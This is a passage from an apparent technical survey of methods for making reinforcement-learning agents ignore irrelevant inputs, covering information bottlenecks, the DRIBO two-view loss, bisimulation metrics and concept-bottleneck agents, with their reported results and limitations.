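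The new CoinRun levels came from the same generator, so this in-distribution test can't show whether the agent was looking for the coin or running to the end of the level. When the coin is always next to the end wall, it adds no information about the best action beyond what the wall provides, so strong compression could remove information about the coin. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that compression does not guarantee robustness when the data distribution changes, though they expect it to help in most environments.

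One of their experiments did include a shortcut. Each training example contained two patterns that indicated its class, but only one of them also appeared in the test data. The other, the shortcut, came in several versions per class. Models trained with the bottleneck found the reliable pattern more often than models trained with other regularization methods, especially when there was little data. This is a favourable case because the shortcut varied more than the reliable pattern, whereas a shortcut such as a brake light or a coloured border looks the same every time.

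### Comparing two views

Fan and Li (2022), in *DRIBO*, use a different signal of what is irrelevant. They alter each observation at random in two ways and assume that whatever the two views do not share has no bearing on the task. For the representations *s*⁽¹⁾ and *s*⁽²⁾ of the two views, the loss at each step is

$$-I\big(s^{(1)}_t; s^{(2)}_t \,\big|\, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p^{(1)}_t \,\|\, p^{(2)}_t\big)$$

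The first term keeps the information that the two views share and that the previous representation and action don't already predict. The second penalizes any difference between the encoder's distributions for the two views.

Fan and Li trained simulated robots with videos of people arranging flowers in the background, then tested them with other kinds of background video. Their method earned 25% more reward on average than the next best one. Removing the compression term from the loss made the results substantially worse, so compression contributed to the performance.

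However, both views were random crops of the same image and shared most of the background, so by the method's own assumption, much of the video should have counted as relevant. Training on long sequences may explain part of the success, since the robot's movements depend on its actions and the video does not. Performance improved significantly as the sequences grew longer, up to 32 steps.

The choice of alterations determines what the method can remove. Cropping leaves the opponent's paddle in Pong visible in most views, so the representation would keep it. Randomly changing colours would remove a misleading colour, but also the difference between a red and a green traffic light.

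Fan and Li's results were mixed on Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Their method beat IDAAC, which uses an adversary to remove irrelevant information, in nine of the games, but in Plunder it scored 5.8 to IDAAC's 23.3.

### Keeping only what predicts reward

Reward offers a more direct definition of relevance. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. Exact equality is rare, so researchers use a distance instead:

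$$d(s_i,s_j) = \max_a\; (1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)\big| + c\,W\big(P(\cdot|s_i,a),\,P(\cdot|s_j,a);\,d\big)$$

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The constant *c*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder so that distances between representations match a version of this distance. For a pair of observations with rewards *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the loss is

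$$\Big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot|z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot|z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

where *P̂* is a learned model that predicts the next representation and γ discounts the future. Suppose two images show the same road and cars under different clouds. The rewards and the futures are equal, so the target distance is 0 and the encoder learns to ignore the clouds. If only one of the images shows a stopped car ahead, the current rewards may still be equal. But if the predicted next representations are 10 apart and γ is 0.9, the target distance is 9, so the encoder has to represent the stopped car before it affects the reward.

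Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with videos in the background and on a simulated highway. The method was substantially more robust to distractions than methods that learn to reconstruct the image. Fan and Li's method consistently beat it in their own tests with video backgrounds.

A spurious attribute that predicts reward also passes this filter. When the car trains in heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night, brightness helps predict the traffic and therefore the reward, so the distance between a bright and a dark image need not be zero. In CoinRun, the distance to the end wall predicts the reward as well as the distance to the coin does.

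The method also needs informative rewards. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) highlights tasks in which the reward is almost always zero or constant. In such tasks, an encoder that gave every image the same representation would meet nearly all of its targets.

Later work has questioned the distance. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that it defines reward differences too imprecisely to represent some situations. They also object to its fixed weights on differences in reward and in future states, because the importance of each changes during training. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five methods of this family. They say that such distances remain difficult to estimate accurately, and that the design choices needed to do so create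 a gap between theory and practice. Because a high return does not prove that an encoder has filtered out distractions, they also measure the filtering directly.

### Inputs that a person can delete

A concept bottleneck limits a model's representation to quantities a person can read. One part of the model turns the input into a list of named concepts, and a second part computes the output from that list alone. A person can inspect the concepts and delete any that should not matter.

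Delfosse and colleagues used this design for the agent that revealed the shortcut in Pong, which was to rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Their model first lists the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed functions then compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and a small network learns to choose actions from these relations. Finally, the researchers convert the network into a decision tree.

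Deleting the opponent from the list of concepts did not make the agent worse at the ordinary game. It scored 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for the version that used every concept, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible. Without knowing where the opponent was, it won by returning the ball at steep angles that were hard to catch.

The repair depended on a person noticing the problem and having an accurate list to edit. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects from the game's memory almost without error. When they simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, agents with a neural network instead of the tree still learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. The list can also leave out something the task needs. For example, it has no concept for maze walls, which an agent would need in Ms. Pac-Man.

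Blüml and colleagues included these decision-tree agents in their 2025 tests on altered Atari games. The trees' scores fell by 20% overall, the smallest drop of any type of agent, and by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games that people also played. Like the other agents that received objects as input, they handled colour changes much better than gameplay changes.
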